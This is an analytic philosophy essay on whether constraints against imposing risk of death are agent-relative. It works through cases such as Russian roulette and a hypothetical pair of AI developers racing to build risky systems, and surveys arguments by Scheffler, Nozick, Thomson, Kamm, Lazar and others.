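# Whether constraints against imposing risk are agent-relative, as constraints against killing are

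## Killing one to prevent more killings, and the same question about risk

In moral philosophy, a constraint is a rule that forbids a type of act, such as killing, even when doing it would bring about a better outcome. Constraints are characteristic of deontology, the family of moral theories on which producing good is not the only thing that makes an act right. Consequentialists hold instead that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Most writing on constraints deals with acts whose results are certain, such as shooting someone dead. But much of what people do, such as driving past schools or running chemical plants, gives others only some chance of dying. Philosophers have said much less about whether there is also a constraint against imposing such risks, and whether it works in the same way as the constraint against killing. The question now matters in practice too, because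 some developers build AI that they themselves think dangerous, on the ground that someone more reckless would build it otherwise.

### The standard case

Suppose two people are each about to kill a stranger. Another person, A, can stop them both, but only by killing a third stranger, and nothing else of moral importance depends on the choice. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes a case like this and holds that, intuitively, A would act wrongly by killing the stranger. A has the same obligation not to kill as the other two, and their readiness to break it does not release A from it. Philosophers often use five would-be killers instead of two and expect the same answer.

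It is less clear how many people give that answer. In a 2020 poll of philosophers, PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 56% of the 1,740 who answered the question were against pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people on the track below, and 22% were for it. But the five are threatened by a runaway trolley rather than a murderer, so the case tests whether one may kill to save lives without testing whether one may kill to prevent other people's killings. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, tested a closer case. Lay participants read about Harry, who can save people from a terrorist attack with a plan that will kill a bystander, and were asked how confident they were that he should go ahead. Answers split about evenly when there were two people to save, but most participants wanted Harry to go ahead when there were a hundred. If anything, this wording overstates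 support for the constraint, since a person can think Harry should hold back without thinking that morality forbids him to act. So "Most people think A may not" fairly describes philosophers' views on a similar case, but overstates how many other people hold that view.

### Whose killings count

The usual diagnosis of the verdict against A is that the constraint is agent-relative. A moral rule is agent-relative when it gives each agent a different aim, such as "that I do not kill". It is agent-neutral when it gives every agent the same aim, such as "that there be fewer killings". (Philosophers have drawn this distinction in at least three ways that do not fit together, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for action* (2011), but the difference in aims is all that the killing case needs.)

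McNaughton and Rawling, in *Deontology*, illustrate the difference with an example of two agents, here called Ann and Ben. Ann can produce ten units of good, after which Ben will produce none, or five, after which Ben will produce six. If Ann's aim is to produce as much good as possible herself, she picks the ten. If she and Ben share the aim that as much good as possible come about, she picks the five, because the total is then eleven. The same reasoning applies to killing, except that the aim is to minimize it. Under the shared aim, A should kill the stranger, since one killing is fewer than two. Under the aim "that I do not kill", A succeeds by not killing the stranger, whatever the other two do.

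That describes the verdict, but the verdict still seems strange. If killing is so bad, why may A not kill one person to prevent more killings? This puzzle is called the paradox of deontology, and its best-known statement comes from Samuel Scheffler, in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985). Scheffler defines an agent-centred restriction as one that an agent sometimes may not violate even where violating it would minimise total violations of that same restriction and would have no other morally relevant effect. He then asks, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?"

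Scheffler argues that the puzzle can trouble people who are not consequentialists too, because it doesn't depend on any theory about which overall states of the world are best. It requires only the assumption that having no violations is morally preferable to having any, together with a principle he calls maximizing rationality: if you accept that a goal is desirable, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, then other things being equal it is rational to take the better option. People rely on that principle all the time in matters that have nothing to do with ethics.

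Scheffler rejects the obvious reply that A has only ever had the agent-relative goal of not killing, which A achieves perfectly by refusing to kill. Anyone who makes this reply must say whether it matters morally that killings happen at all. If it doesn't, it is hard to say why A should refrain from a killing that would benefit A. Nobody finds it paradoxical when an egoist's success leaves other people worse placed to pursue their own goals, because egoism is concerned only with the agent's interests, whereas morality is supposed to look beyond them. If instead killings are objectionable wherever they occur, A's personal goal seems to derive its force from that wider objection, and it is odd to put the derived goal ahead of its source.

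Scheffler did not think he had refuted constraints. He thought that a defender must either find some reason for them beyond the badness of the acts they forbid, or show that practical reason allows for something other than maximizing. He could not see how to do either.

Robert Nozick, who wrote *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), would have rejected the demand to count violations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains his view through a case in which W is going to kill X, Y and Z, and A can prevent it only by killing B. A moral theory might treat the right not to be killed as a goal, so that everyone should reduce the number of murders. Nozick called such a theory a "utilitarianism of rights", and it would require A to murder B. He held instead that rights are side constraints, which limit what A may do in pursuit of any goal, including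 protecting rights. W violates the constraint three times by killing X, Y and Z, but those violations do not count as A's, and A can comply only by leaving B alone. For Nozick this expresses B's inviolability, the moral standing of a person whom others may not harm merely to protect someone else.

Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold when keeping them would lead to what he called "catastrophic moral horror". An AI that might kill everyone fits that description as well as anything does.

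### A chance of death in place of each killing

The same kind of case can involve a risk of death instead of certain death. Five people are each about to point a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a different stranger and pull the trigger once. A can stop all five, but only by doing the same thing to a sixth stranger. If A does nothing, the chance that at least one person dies is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%. If A acts, the chance is one in six, or about 17%. Each trigger pull is a risk imposition, an act that gives another person a chance of suffering harm. May A pull the trigger?

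Suppose A can prevent five other people from imposing a larger risk by imposing a smaller one. The question is whether imposing a risk, when it would otherwise be wrong, becomes permissible merely because it prevents others from imposing a greater one. If the constraint against imposing risk is agent-neutral, A may impose the smaller risk, and perhaps must, because everyone shares the aim that people impose less risk on each other. If the constraint is agent-relative, A's aim is "that I do not impose such a risk", and the larger risk from the other five does not make it permissible for A to impose the smaller one.

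The words "that would otherwise be wrong" are needed because no plausible morality forbids every act that raises someone's chance of death. Nozick asked how small the probability of a rights-violating harm could be and still violate a right. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* raises the same question about deontological duties, and notes that a ban on every increase in probability would rule out driving a car and make social life impossible. The revolver is a cleaner test than a car because its risk is well outside what people ordinarily tolerate.

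Evidence is mixed on whether lay people judge imposing risk by the same standard as killing. Nelkin and colleagues asked whether a man should set off a rocket that would destroy a missile and save five people, and varied the harm the rocket would do while keeping the expected number of deaths at one. Participants were about as willing to accept a 1% chance of killing a hundred bystanders as the certain death of one, which suggests that they applied the same standard to both. But people also seem to give extra weight to certain death. When participants had to choose between two plans for saving two people, they preferred a 25% chance of killing four bystanders to the certain death of one. In another experiment, they were confident that Harry should raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0% to 25% to save two people, but that he should not raise it from 75% to 100% to do so.

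Uncertainty about the rescue had a different effect. Participants generally favoured sacrificing four people to save five for sure, but generally opposed sacrificing four for a 1% chance of saving five hundred. None of these experiments involved an agent who imposes one risk to reduce another, where both the harm and the rescue are uncertain.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous between objective chance and chance relative to the agent's evidence. Once A has spun the cylinder and it has come to rest, the bullet either lies under the hammer or does not, so the objective chance of death is close to one or close to zero. A does not know which, and the figure of one in six describes A's evidence. Rowe treats the two readings separately in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*. The choice between them matters here because, if risk meant objective chance, A would either be killing someone or be doing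 nothing dangerous, and in a great many everyday cases there would be no separate question about risk.

Agents also have to act on the evidence they have. McNaughton and Rawling use an example of Donald Regan's in which one option is sure to produce nine units of good and the other has an even chance of producing ten or none. The agent ought to take the nine even if, unknown to the agent, the gamble would in fact produce ten. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, likewise treats the permissibility of risky activities as relative to evidence. On this reading, the size of a risk depends on what the agent's evidence supports, not on how confident the agent feels.

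### Careful and Rival

Suppose there are two AI developers, Careful and Rival. If Careful stays out, Rival will build a powerful AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone. If Careful builds first, its own AI has a 4% chance of killing everyone, and the chance that Rival's will do so falls to 3%, perhaps because Rival copies Careful's precautions. These numbers are invented. Burri argues that moral theories should rely less on quantified individual risks, but exact figures are useful here because they keep uncertainty about the size of the risks separate from the moral question.

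If Careful builds, humanity has to survive both AIs. Assume that the two failures are independent, so that one going wrong makes the other no more or less likely. The chance of surviving both is then 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.9312, and the total risk is

1 − (0.96 × 0.97) = 0.0688, or about 6.9%.

If Careful stays out, the total risk remains at 10%. Building lowers the total by 3.1 percentage points, but Careful achieves this by imposing a 4% risk of its own.

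Assuming that the two AIs fail independently simplifies the calculation, but dropping the assumption changes little. If they never failed together, the total risk would be 4% plus 3%, or 7%. If Rival's could fail only where Careful's did too, it would be 4%. Careful's entry reduces the danger anywhere in that range. With eight billion people alive, the reduction of 3.1 percentage points means about 250 million fewer expected deaths, while Careful's own 4% means 320 million expected deaths from its product.

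An agent-neutral rule against imposing risk requires Careful to build, because building lowers the total risk from 10% to 6.9%. An agent-relative rule limits the risk that Careful itself imposes, which is 4%. Assuming that a 4% chance of killing everyone is more than a developer may ordinarily impose, this rule forbids Careful to build, even though everyone is in more danger if it stays out.

So far, the risk case has the same structure as the killing case, with probabilities added. But the two differ in three ways, any of which might change the answer.

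If Careful builds its AI, there is only a 4% chance that the AI will kill anyone, whereas A's act is certain to kill the stranger.

Any harm from Careful's AI is also a side effect. Harry's plan works only if the bystander dies, whereas Careful's plan goes best if its AI never hurts anyone. Some deontologists hold that the strict prohibition covers only harm the agent intends, as an end or as a means. On such views, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, an agent who merely risks or foresees deaths might be able to justify the act by the killings it prevents.

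The same people also bear both risks. Everyone whom Careful endangers was already in danger from Rival, and Careful's entry lowers each person's chance of dying from 10% to about 6.9%. A, by contrast, kills someone who was in no danger, to benefit two others. Nozick argued against sacrificing people because they are separate. One person can sensibly accept a harm to avoid a greater one, but when A kills B to save X, the harm and the benefit fall to different people. Brandon Hogan describes a killing case that is somewhat closer to Careful's. B announces that unless A kills C, B will kill C and five other people, so C will die either way. But C gains nothing if A complies, whereas Careful's entry gives everyone alive a better chance of survival, though none of them has agreed to the exchange.

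## What is wrong with exposing someone to a risk

A constraint has to forbid something. When A kills the stranger, what A has done wrong is clear, because the stranger is dead. But if Careful builds its AI, there is a 93% chance, on the figures above, that both AIs turn out harmless and nobody dies. If building the AI was still wrong in that case, what was wrong with it?

Philosophers have given three main answers. One is that a risky act is wrong because of the harm it may do, so risking a death is wrong only because the act may be a killing. Another is that putting people at risk already harms or wrongs them, whatever happens next. The third is that a risky act is wrong because it shows disregard for people.

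The choice between these answers affects whether the constraint against imposing risk is agent-relative. If imposing a risk of death is wrong only because it might be a killing, the constraint against it should have the same form as the constraint against killing. If risk or disregard is a wrong of its own kind, an agent-relative constraint against imposing risk needs a separate defence, because a person could accept the aim "that I do not kill" and still think only that there should be less risk in the world.

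### Thomson's Russian roulette

The best test of what is wrong with exposing someone to a risk is a case of pure risk, one that never turns into harm, fear or disruption. In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) imagines playing Russian roulette on an unsuspecting man. She pulls the trigger on an empty chamber, and the man never finds out. Surely she acted wrongly, yet he is unharmed and nothing in his life has gone differently.

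The case counts against the simplest view about harm, that an act is wrong only if it actually hurts someone. On that view, Careful's act couldn't be called wrong until its AI had killed everyone. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, finds the view common among philosophers of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. She suspects they hold it because private lawsuits usually begin after an injury. Elsewhere in the law, though, the state punishes drunk drivers who hit nobody. The view also can't guide anyone's choices, since people have to choose before they know what will happen.

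Thomson rejects one argument that the man had a right against the risk. According to this argument, people would often rather be sure of getting a bruise than face a small chance of death, so the chance of death may itself be a harm, and everyone agrees that people have rights against harm. She replies that preferring a minor harm to a risk of a major one does not make the risk a harm.

If people had a right not to be put at risk, a single act could also infringe the rights of a great many people. In another of her cases, D throws a log onto a highway, and C, who walks to work that way, sees it in time to avoid tripping. G was in Hong Kong that day, but might have changed plans, flown home and tripped over the log. D would then seem to have infringed a right of G's, and of everyone else who could have got there. Restricting the right to high risks raises the question of how high, and the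 log poses no single risk to measure, because C might have suffered a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck.

Thomson answers that the roulette was wrong because it imposed a high risk of harm and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. On this account an act can be wrong without infringing anyone's rights, which is awkward for anyone who, like Nozick, derives constraints from the victim's rights. A point Smith makes in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* gives some reason to resist the account: a bystander could have used even extreme force to stop a person from imposing such a risk, and the state could fairly punish that person afterwards. People normally think such measures appropriate when someone threatens another person's rights.

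### Whether the risk is itself a harm

If the risk itself harmed the man, he would have a straightforward complaint. John Oberdiek defends a view like this in *Imposing Risk* (2017). He starts from Joseph Raz's idea that people can shape their own lives only if they have enough worthwhile options. Suppose someone sets a trap on a path near your house. You never take the path and never learn of the trap, but walking there is no longer a safe option. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk can likewise narrow a person's safe options, which sets back the person's interest in autonomy even if no injury follows. According to a review of the book in Jotwell, an online law journal, he measures the risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have in the agent's place.

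In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, Rowe argues that this way of measuring risk undermines the view. Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and has not noticed her. She reasonably believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. On her evidence, there is a one-in-six chance that she will kill him, though the gun could not have shot him. Unlike a trap, which is a physical thing on the path, Beth's one-in-six chance exists only in her mind, and Rowe cannot see how one person's degree of belief could take an option away from somebody else. If Adam noticed the gun and fled, he would suffer fear and lose his place on the bench, but then the risk would no longer be pure.

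Claire Finkelstein holds that objective risks are the harmful ones, because people have an interest in avoiding real chances of injury. Rowe answers with the example of a lottery machine that holds twenty balls and fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes out. The risk could harm Adam only while the balls are tumbling, because there is no risk before the machine starts or after a ball comes out. But suppose a perfect predictor foresees that number 13 will not come out. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew of the prediction would pay nothing to stop the machine, yet stopping it would be worth something if the tumbling itself were harming him.

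This argument depends heavily on the predictor. If the draw were truly undetermined, nobody could know the result in advance, and even the best-informed guardian would pay to switch the machine off. In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefansson (2024) replies to Rowe that pure objective risk can be a harm if objective probability is understood appropriately. But that would be of limited use in judging Careful, because its 4% describes the evidence about its AI and, as Rowe notes, agents usually cannot tell what objective risks they are imposing.

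Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, raises other objections. In his version of the roulette case the victim is asleep, and it is hard to name an option that she loses. Babies have no autonomy to set back, yet playing roulette on a baby is clearly wrong. Appealing to people's desire not to be at risk doesn't help much either. Someone may want snow only to ski, and if he never goes skiing, the snow does him no good. Most people likewise want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm, so a risk that causes no harm frustrates no desire that matters for its own sake. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, has since defended the desire-based view.

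Bowen also objects to every version of the idea that risk is a harm. Suppose someone gives one person a 50% chance of an electric shock and another a 25% chance of the same shock, and both people get it. If the shock counts as 100 units of harm and each risk counts as its expected harm, the first person has suffered 150 units and the second 125, which is hard to believe, since they got the same shock. Finkelstein replies that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk once it comes. But then the shock adds only 50 units of harm for the first person and 75 for the second.

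Even if its defenders can meet these objections, the view surprisingly implies that Careful makes everyone better off. Bowen uses a standard definition on which an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If being at risk makes people worse off, Careful's entry benefits them by lowering their risk. When no catastrophe happens, nobody can complain that Careful left them at greater risk. They might complain of months of worry about its AI, and *On the harm of imposing risk of harm* (2021) accepts that imposing a risk can be wrong because of the distress it causes. But without Careful, Rival's AI would have given them more to worry about. So a constraint that forbids Careful to build needs the further premise that Careful must not impose risk itself, however much risk it removes, and that premise is what is in dispute.

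Exposing someone to a risk might instead wrong them without harming them. Bowen suggests that people have a right to be safe from harm, meaning that others could not easily have harmed them. He borrows Timothy Williamson's comparison between a ball at the bottom of a hole and a ball on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but the second easily could have. Like the ball on the cone, the sleeper came to no harm but easily could have.

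It is unclear whether Careful violates this right. Bowen's formal condition requires only that the act leave the victim worse off in some nearby possibility. The possibility that Careful's AI kills everyone when Rival's would not have may well qualify. But Bowen also describes the shooter as making the sleeper less safe than she would otherwise have been, and Careful makes people safer. In ordinary roulette, the act both meets the formal condition and makes the victim less safe. Which of these matters for Careful depends on whether the right concerns what Careful does to people or how safe they are overall.

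### Whether the wrong lies in disregard

Someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger treats the stranger's life as if it hardly mattered, even if the stranger survives. Lazar (2017) builds on this thought in *Risky Killing*, claiming that, other things equal, killing an innocent person is objectively worse the more likely the act was, when the agent acted, to kill an innocent person.

In Lazar's example, Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was stuck inside. In one version, someone had checked the building, and there was a 1% chance that anyone was there. In the other, Allie could hear a voice that might have come from a television, and the chance was 80%. Lazar thinks the killing itself is worse in the second version, though it is natural to say that the killing is equally bad in both and that Allie is just more to blame in the second.

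Lazar gives two grounds. The first is disrespect. By going ahead for the sake of profit, Allie reveals what she thinks a life is worth. If she goes ahead at a risk of 80%, she values sparing an innocent person at no more than 1.25 times the profit, and at 1%, at no more than 100 times. The second ground is security, which Lazar defines as escaping wrongful harm without having to be lucky. At 80%, Allie shows that she would go ahead at any risk that high or lower, so she makes Bruce's survival depend much more on luck than she would at 1%. Both grounds concern what her act reveals about her, so Lazar uses the probability that she sincerely and sanely believes.

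The same considerations apply to people who survive. In Lazar's example, Allie exposes Charlie to the same risk as Bruce, but Charlie escapes unhurt. She damaged the security of both men, though she violated only Bruce's right to life. If the building was empty and nobody had any prospect of being in it, he thinks she wronged nobody, however reckless she was. After a launch without a catastrophe, it might be hard to say which case Careful's resembles. If its AI came close to causing disaster, everyone alive is in Charlie's position. If the AI was safe all along, Careful's case looks more like the empty building, and a 4% estimate made beforehand does not settle which it was.

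Fried objects to accounts that rest on contempt. When someone points a loaded gun at your head and pulls the trigger, the main thing wrong is that they could have killed you, and their contempt for you is secondary. People express contempt in many ways that nobody thinks of banning, and this one differs because it is dangerous. Plenty of dangerous behaviour, such as driving at 45 miles an hour on a crowded street with a limit of 30, also shows far less contempt. Lazar can grant that the danger matters more and still maintain that disregard makes things worse. His appeal to security is more vulnerable, because he counts insecurity as an additional harm to Bruce, and Bowen's two shock victims are a problem for any account that adds such a harm.

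The argument from disrespect also depends on what the agent could have done instead. Allie could have left the building standing and endangered nobody, which is why going ahead puts a ceiling on the value she sets on a life. Careful's alternative is a 10% risk that everyone dies. A developer that cared about nothing except human lives would prefer 6.9%, so the decision to build puts no ceiling on how much Careful values them. (A developer that builds for the money and uses Rival as an excuse is another matter.)

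Lazar thinks some disrespect remains even in a justified killing. If the building were about to collapse onto a school full of children, Allie could permissibly demolish it, but she would still disrespect Bruce and undermine his security. Careful's act might likewise be open to an objection even though it makes everyone safer. But in the school case the greater good outweighs the objection, and a constraint is supposed to forbid an act even when the act would achieve at least some greater goods. A defender of an agent-relative constraint would have to show why agents must not act with disregard even to prevent more disregard by others, and Lazar's two grounds do not show this.

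He comes closer when he says that other things affecting Bruce's security may be bad for Bruce but are irrelevant to judging what Allie did. By that reasoning, we would judge Careful's act by its own 4% and ignore the fall in Rival's risk. The cases differ, though, because Careful's act causes that fall, whereas Allie's did nothing to make Bruce safer from anyone else.

### One act seen at two times

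Fried's deeper objection is that there is no separate act of risking whose wrongness needs explaining. She writes that imposing a risk and imposing a harm are "identical conduct viewed from an ex ante and ex post perspective". Pulling the trigger is one act. Before the outcome is known, we call it imposing a one-in-six risk, and afterwards, if the victim dies, we call it a killing.

She shows that applying different standards to the two descriptions can produce contradictory answers. Suppose a regulator weighs the benefits and dangers of an AIDS vaccine and approves it. In its first year the vaccine saves thousands of lives and kills one person. A court then finds that the company breached a duty not to injure. If the court means that the company must compensate the family, its finding is compatible with the regulator's approval. If it means that the company should never have sold the vaccine,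 it contradicts the regulator, and the company cannot tell whether it should go on selling.

Maheshwari (2024) defends Unificationism, the view that risking an act of a certain kind is wrong because acts of that kind are wrong, even if the risk comes to nothing. On this view, pulling the trigger in Thomson's roulette case was wrong because it might have killed the man, and killing him would have been wrong. This explanation doesn't require that the risk itself insulted him or harmed him in some unseen way.

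On this account, the constraint against imposing a risk of death is agent-relative if the constraint against killing is. Suppose that A's aim is "that I do not kill". When A does not know whether an act will kill, A pursues that aim by avoiding acts that may turn out to be A's own killings. Uncertainty about the result gives A no new reason to be as concerned with killings by others as with A's own. It would be odd if A were forbidden to shoot one person to stop five shootings, but could shoot as soon as there was some doubt about whether the gun would fire.

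The constraint against imposing risk would have the same form as the constraint against killing, but it might be weaker, since an act with a 4% chance of killing may be much easier to justify than one that is sure to kill. It would also have the same limits. If the constraint against killing covers only intended killings, the constraint against imposing risk would not cover the deaths that Careful risks causing.

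Fried uses the point against constraints. A rule against risking harm cannot forbid every risk, so it needs a test of which risks are acceptable, and she argues that the proposed tests tend to amount to adding up gains and losses across people. Some defenders of rights concede this about risk but keep a constraint against harm, which is inconsistent if harming and risking harm are the same act.

They do have a reply, because Fried's point connects a game of roulette before the trigger pull with the same game afterwards, but not with firing a fully loaded gun, which is a different act even beforehand. Someone could therefore hold that a constraint governs acts that are nearly certain to kill and that cost-benefit reasoning governs smaller risks, without judging any act by both standards. That person would have to say at what probability one standard replaces the other. Maheshwari's account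 avoids this switch between standards, because it traces the wrong of both roulette and firing the loaded gun to the wrong of killing.

If risky acts are wrong because they are possible killings, everyone's survival does not show that Careful acted permissibly, because building its AI had a 4% chance, on the evidence, of killing everyone. The fall in Rival's risk is a real benefit, but it reduces the chance of a killing by Rival, not by Careful. If the constraint against killing is agent-relative and covers unintended deaths, that benefit does not by itself make Careful's 4% risk permissible, just as preventing two killings does not make it permissible for A to commit one.

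## Why a constraint does not tell us to minimise violations, and whether the reasons cover risk

The reason for the constraint against killing determines whether it covers unintended deaths and whether it really is agent-relative. Scheffler asked the constraint's defenders for a reason beyond the badness of killing, because badness alone seems to favour fewer killings. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, argues that finding such a reason is not enough. Suppose a defender identifies something valuable that A respects by refusing to kill and could not promote by killing. That would make sense of A's refusal, but the defender would still have to say why this value should matter more than the lives of the two people who are about to die.

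### Using people as a means

Nozick rested side constraints on Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means, so nobody may sacrifice or use them for other ends without their consent. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, makes this principle more precise. You treat people as a means if you do something to them for some end and intend their presence or participation to help bring it about. You treat them as a mere means if, in addition, they have not consented and could reasonably refuse to. Roughly, they can reasonably refuse if they would suffer at least as much from being used as any other individual would from their being spared. In Portmore's example, Juan can reasonably refuse a severe headache that would spare several other people a mild one each, because none of them would suffer as badly as he would. He can't reasonably refuse the same headache if it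 would save several lives.

By this test A may not kill the stranger, who has as much to lose as either of the people A would save. Their number makes no difference, because the test compares people one at a time. Nozick similarly thought that no larger being, made up of all three people, benefits when the stranger dies. Bruns replies that the reasons still combine for A, who has two separate people to save and only one to spare. The defender might answer that A may not use the stranger because he is inviolable, and that he is inviolable because he is a separate person. But his separateness was supposed to explain why saving two does not justify killing one, so Bruns thinks the argument risks being circular.

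The principle against using people as a means does cover some risks. In the revolver case, A needs somebody to endanger and so uses the sixth stranger, even though the plan doesn't require him to die. Careful doesn't need the people its AI endangers, because they contribute nothing to making Rival's AI safer. So the principle forbids A from pulling the trigger but doesn't forbid Careful from building its AI.

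### Aiming at evil

Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), looks for the reason in the agent's relation to the harm. In his example, a driver's friends are badly injured in a crash on a lonely road. The only person nearby, an old woman with a car, gets frightened and locks herself in the bathroom. The driver could make her reveal where the keys are by twisting her grandchild's arm. Nagel thinks there is a reason against doing this that does not depend on weighing the child's pain against the friends' injuries. A person who aims at a harm, even as a means, has to let the harm guide what they do. If the child doesn't scream loudly enough, the driver has to twist harder. This is wrong, on Nagel's view, because people should be trying to get rid of evil, not to bring it about.

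This explanation is plainly agent-relative. The reason against killing the stranger is that A would be aiming at a death, and that would be true however many deaths other people were aiming at. In a passage that Bruns quotes, Dougherty objects that A's only reason for refusing then seems to be to avoid dirtying A's own hands, and finds it hard to believe that such a reason could require more people to die. Bruns thinks this objection is mistaken. A politician who makes a justified but ugly bargain may have dirty hands, but if killing the stranger is simply wrong, A's refusal is no more self-indulgent than any other refusal to act wrongly. Bruns worries instead that not killing people seems to be a concern that everyone shares, and that it is hard to see why it should matter so much to A which killings are A's.

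Nagel's explanation does not fit risk well. A does not aim at the sixth stranger's death, since A would be content with an empty chamber. A does aim at putting him in danger, but whether danger is an evil in itself is disputed, as Rowe's and Bowen's arguments showed. Careful aims at neither death nor danger. If it could reduce its 4% risk to zero, it would, and the rest of its plan could go ahead unchanged.

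### How much of a constraint covers side effects

A developer could therefore accept both Nozick's explanation and Nagel's and build anyway. But it would be surprising if the constraint never applied to deaths that are side effects. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagines doctors who can save five patients by manufacturing a gas. Making it will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they cannot move. That patient's death does not help the doctors, yet it seems wrong for them to make the gas. Some constraint against foreseen killing must explain this, and it can't be a rule against using people or aiming at their deaths.

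Frances Kamm, a leading defender of constraints, has proposed a principle based more on causes than on intentions. As Bruns presents it, people may cause harm when saving a greater number from comparable harm, provided that whatever produces the good does not cause the harm more directly than it causes the good. Pushing a man off a footbridge into the path of a trolley fails this test, because the trolley has to hit him before anyone is safe.

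It is hard to say whether Careful passes. In Careful's favour, nobody has to be harmed before Rival's AI becomes safer. But Careful's AI is dangerous as soon as it is running, while Rival's risk falls only later, once Rival has copied the precautions. In that respect, building the AI is like making the gas, which poisons one patient directly and saves the other five only after the doctors give it to them.

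People are more relaxed about small risks. Preston-Roedder (2017), in *Civic Trust*, describes police officers deciding whether to chase a violent criminal by car. They might injure a bystander, but if they let him go he may commit more violent crimes. Preston-Roedder thinks that officers who are willing to give chase when the risk is proportionate to the good they expect to do are no less worthy of other people's trust. This case is close to the report's opening question about risk, since the chase endangers some people to protect others from violence, and it seems that the officers may go ahead.

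So a constraint against foreseen harm probably exists, but it gives way much more easily than the constraint against intended killing, at least when the risk is small. How easily it gives way matters a lot for Careful. By entering, Careful lowers Rival's risk by seven percentage points and adds four of its own, so it prevents 1.75 expected deaths for each one it causes. The doctors would save five lives for each one they took, and that did not seem enough. If Careful were endangering one half of humanity to protect the other half at that 1.75-to-one ratio, the constraint would very likely forbid it.

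### Inviolability and being worth saving

Kamm defends constraints mainly by appeal to the standing of the people they protect. Suppose morality permitted A to kill the stranger to prevent two killings. The stranger's right not to be killed would then be weaker than if morality forbade this. He has that right simply as a person, so everybody's right would be equally weak, including the rights of the two people A saves. And beings whom others may kill for such a reason are less important than beings whom they may not. A morality with this permission might save more people, Kamm writes, but they would be "less worth saving in our eyes".

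On this view, a permission to kill lowers people's standing, but a killing does not, because the victim was still someone whom it was wrong to kill. The two would-be killers therefore do not threaten their victims' standing, and A could not protect it by killing the stranger. This gives Kamm a value that A can respect but cannot increase by killing, which is what a solution to Scheffler's puzzle requires.

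It is less clear why people should care more about their standing than about staying alive. Bruns imagines a lottery that randomly assigns three people to the places of the stranger and the two others. Beforehand, they vote on whether morality should permit the killing. Each could sensibly reason that permitting it raises their chance of survival from one in three to two in three, and that a higher status would do them little good if they were dead. Kamm answers that a world of more important beings is a better world. As Bruns notes, Kamm seems to infer that people have a certain status from the fact that it would be good if they did, which is like concluding that it isn't raining because it would be better if it weren't. Bruns thinks the argument can be repaired, but only to show that a belief in constraints is coherent, not that there are any.

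Shelly Kagan has a more direct objection. A person's importance shows both in what others may not do to them and in what others must do to save them. If A may kill the stranger, others may do more to each person, but each person also has a stronger claim to be saved. Kagan asks why the first should count for more. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen makes the same point about harms that others may not allow a person to suffer. Michael Otsuka argues that a right against torture would have little value if you were not permitted to resist the torturer, so the power to enforce a right seems to be part of its value. Rights that others could enforce even at a bystander's expense would then be more valuable still.

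Kamm replies that people have standing individually. A would kill the stranger to save two people, but not to save either of them alone. If people had a high standing as beings worth saving, others would have to go to great lengths to save even one person in danger.

Bruns adds an argument about two imaginary people who live under different moralities. Under Jen's, others may not kill her even to prevent more killings. Under Joe's, others must save him even if they have to kill a smaller number of people to do it. Suppose Jen's death would save two others, and so would Joe's. A passer-by ought to rescue Jen, because killing her is wrong, but ought to let Joe die, because his morality requires his death. So Joe has less protection than Jen against being killed, and he is not clearly more entitled to rescue.

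Burri (2015), a defender of Kamm, accepts in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm* that Kagan's objection is sound, and advises against appealing to people's importance at all. She instead defends strict rights by arguing that they suit beings who direct their own lives, because such rights give each person the main say over what happens to their own body and mind.

Inviolability looks harder to defend once risk comes in. If inviolability meant that nobody may ever endanger you, every car journey would be a violation, and in a world where everyone imposes some risk, nobody would be inviolable. Kamm's account avoids this by making inviolability a matter of degree. The more circumstances there are in which others may not harm you, the more inviolable you are. Portmore gives an example of such a limited constraint, a rule that forbids taking a chance *n* of murdering someone unless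 doing so saves at least *n* × 1,000 lives. In his example, Paola can spin a wheel that is certain to save 499 people but has a 50% chance of killing Aditya, an innocent bystander. She may not spin it, because a 50% chance would be permitted only if it saved at least 500 lives. The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, but the rule shows how people could be well protected against risk without being immune to it.

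Bruns prefers a status that people either have or lack, which he calls hyperinviolability. A being has it if others may not harm it in certain ways even to protect more beings of the same kind from the same harm. A similar status for risk could give you a claim that others not expose you to more than ordinary danger merely to spare other people a greater danger. People could have this claim and still drive cars, because it limits the reasons for which others may endanger you and does not promise safety. But Bruns reserves hyperinviolability for beings that others can wrong, so the extension to risk works only if endangering people wrongs them. Bowen thinks it does, but Thomson's account of the roulette case suggests that it may not.

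### A constraint that everyone shares

If the stranger's standing is what makes killing him wrong, it seems odd that the wrongness should matter especially to A. Kieran Setiya, in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018), argues that ordinary moral judgements about killing do not support agent-relativity. When you should not harm one person to benefit others, he writes, in general "you should not want others to do so either". *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) finds this convincing. Setiya concludes that consequentialists can refuse to kill. According to *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), which objects to his definition, he counts a view as consequentialist if it tells people to do whatever has the consequences they should prefer, and if what they should prefer does not depend on who they are. A view can meet both conditions and still hold that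 people should prefer five killings to one killing that would prevent them.

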